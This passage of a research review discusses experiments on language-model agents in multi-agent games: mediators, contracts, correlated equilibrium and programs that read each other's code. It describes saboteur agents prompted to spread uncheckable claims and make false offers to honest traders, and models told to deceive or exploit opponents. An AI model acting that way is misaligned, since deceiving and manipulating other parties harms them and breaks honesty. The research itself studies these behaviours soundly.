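Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, and improved the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. Under the most damaging version, the saboteurs made honest traders suspicious of one another with claims the traders couldn't check, and took up their time with offers the saboteurs didn't intend to honour. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in rounds 51 to 100. Over the whole run, honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350, but the market kept working.

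Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust, which they define as doing well compared with a market that has no mechanism and faces the same attack. However, they ran the strongest attack only against mediation. The score of 1209 for communication alone comes from a market with simple cheats, so we don't know how much of mediation's benefit would remain if both markets faced the strongest attack.

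The biggest weakness is that Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with a single model that is now old. The first version of their saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, from 1556 to 1773. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally helped by giving honest agents more partners to trade with, but the increase could also be due to chance. Mediation's lead over the second-best condition is only slightly larger, at 15%. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses 30 runs per condition for a much simpler game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

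### Why contracts succeeded in one study and failed in the other

Contracts were the most effective mechanism in CoopEval but did slightly worse than communication alone in the marketplace study, which used "contract" to mean something different.

In CoopEval, one contract covers the whole game. The players vote on it, sign it once and then choose their actions, and the payments follow automatically. The proposer can make the payments large enough to remove any gain from defecting.

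In the marketplace, any two agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade they wanted to protect. Agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and left 725 unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, one side broke 708, or 21.3%. The penalty was always 6, the value of two units of goods, so it may have been too small to deter cheating on larger trades. Agents became less willing to sign after someone had broken a contract with them.

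The alternatives to signing a contract also differed. In CoopEval, a model that turned down a contract faced a one-off dilemma in which nearly everyone defected. In the marketplace, an agent could trade directly with a partner it had known for many rounds. Without a formal mechanism, agents there earned 318 in the first 50 rounds, 89% of what they earned with mediation. An agent with reliable partners had little to gain from a contract, which also required extra steps.

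Ng and Shen attribute part of the failure to low trading volume, since agents made only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication alone. But utility was only 7% lower with 78% fewer trades, and it was highest with mediation, where agents made only 8,330 trades. So the number of trades is a poor guide to how much agents gained from them. With one run per condition, the 7% difference could also be due to chance.

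Mediation avoided most of this friction because agents chose the rule once and could then protect a trade with a single action. The two studies are therefore consistent with the idea that a mechanism works better when the players agree on it once and it then enforces itself, which is a simpler explanation than ranking mediators against contracts.

### What the experiments took for granted

In both studies, the mediator was a fixed rule that the experimenters' software carried out. The models had no reason to doubt that it would follow the published rule, and it had no stake in the outcome. It didn't ask players for private information, and its rule involved no random draws that a player could exploit by learning them early. Ng and Shen's saboteurs attacked the traders' trust in one another but never attacked the mediator.

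The mediator never had to read code or predict what a player would do. So the results show that language models can design and use a mediator they have good reason to trust, but the experiments didn't test whether a mediator can earn that trust, which would be harder for a language model.

The mediators were also weaker than those in Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory. In CoopEval, the mediator had to choose the same action for every player who delegated, based only on how many did. It could not randomize, so it could not use a lottery to decide who got the better side of an unequal outcome, or punish a player who did not delegate by secretly drawing the others' actions from a joint distribution.

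### Advice and random draws

Tewolde and colleagues left recommending mediators out of CoopEval because advice can't make players choose a dominated action.

In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) apply the theory of correlated equilibrium to language models without giving the models any advice. They collected 201,600 one-off decisions from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their theory relaxes the obedience inequalities so that each player can gain up to a certain amount, called the slack, by switching away from an action. It predicts the distribution closest to uniform among those that satisfy the relaxed inequalities.

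When its slacks were fitted to the data, this theory described games between AI players better overall than a standard theory in which players make noisy choices independently. But it is also more flexible. In a two-by-two game, it has four slacks to fit only three independent probabilities, while the standard theory has at most two parameters. And the better fit doesn't show whether a language model would obey a mediator. Researchers could test this by repeating Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with language models.

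A mediator might be especially useful to language models as a source of randomness. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played against the exact equilibrium strategy in 27 games. One model almost always chose an action that the equilibrium allows, and seemed to play as well as the equilibrium strategy. But no model mixed its actions in the equilibrium proportions. The models lost little from this in those games, but they could lose much more where a threat depends on an unpredictable draw, as when two players have to punish a third.

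Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model for a probability distribution and drawing the action from it themselves. A mediator that draws actions for its clients would also avoid the problem.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Players can do without a mediator if they can read and understand each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can understand such code and what they do with it.

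Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first showed language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time, so it wasn't just recognising familiar strategies by name. Models made more mistakes with programs that randomize.

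This is easier than what a program equilibrium requires, because the opponent in the test always cooperates. In a program game, a player has to predict how the other program will respond to the player's own program, whose behavior may in turn depend on the other program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each copy then received the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each run, with ten runs for each pairing.

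Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to deceive when it helped. All three types generally earned most against a cooperative opponent. The deceptive type wrote more programs that tried to exploit or mislead the opponent, but didn't earn much more than its opponents.

The programs relied on their opponent's code much more in the first round of writing than in later rounds. The models still adapted to each other by studying the previous program and rewriting their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

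The experiment is weak evidence for cooperation through code because players in a repeated game can cooperate without reading any code. Tit for tat, for example, needs only the opponent's past moves. A one-off game would be a better test because players would have only the code to respond to.

The results of simulated selection also depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the starting mix determined whether the cooperative or the deceptive type took over. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the pure payoff maximisers always took over. Selection therefore favoured cooperation less reliably here than it did with a mediator in CoopEval, although the two studies used different models and games.

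Glass's tournament consists of one-shot encounters, and a language model decides the outcome of each from the players' written strategies. The winner was "share if and only if the other would share with me", which received a share in eight of its nine encounters. The strategy of always taking received a share only once, from the strategy of always sharing.

The unconditionally generous strategy came second to last and received a share in only five encounters. Three strategies deliberately refused to share with it, including one that punishes anyone who supports exploiters. Glass chose which strategies to enter, so the ranking could change with different competitors. But the tournament shows that strategies can reward and punish one another in a single encounter when a language model reads them.
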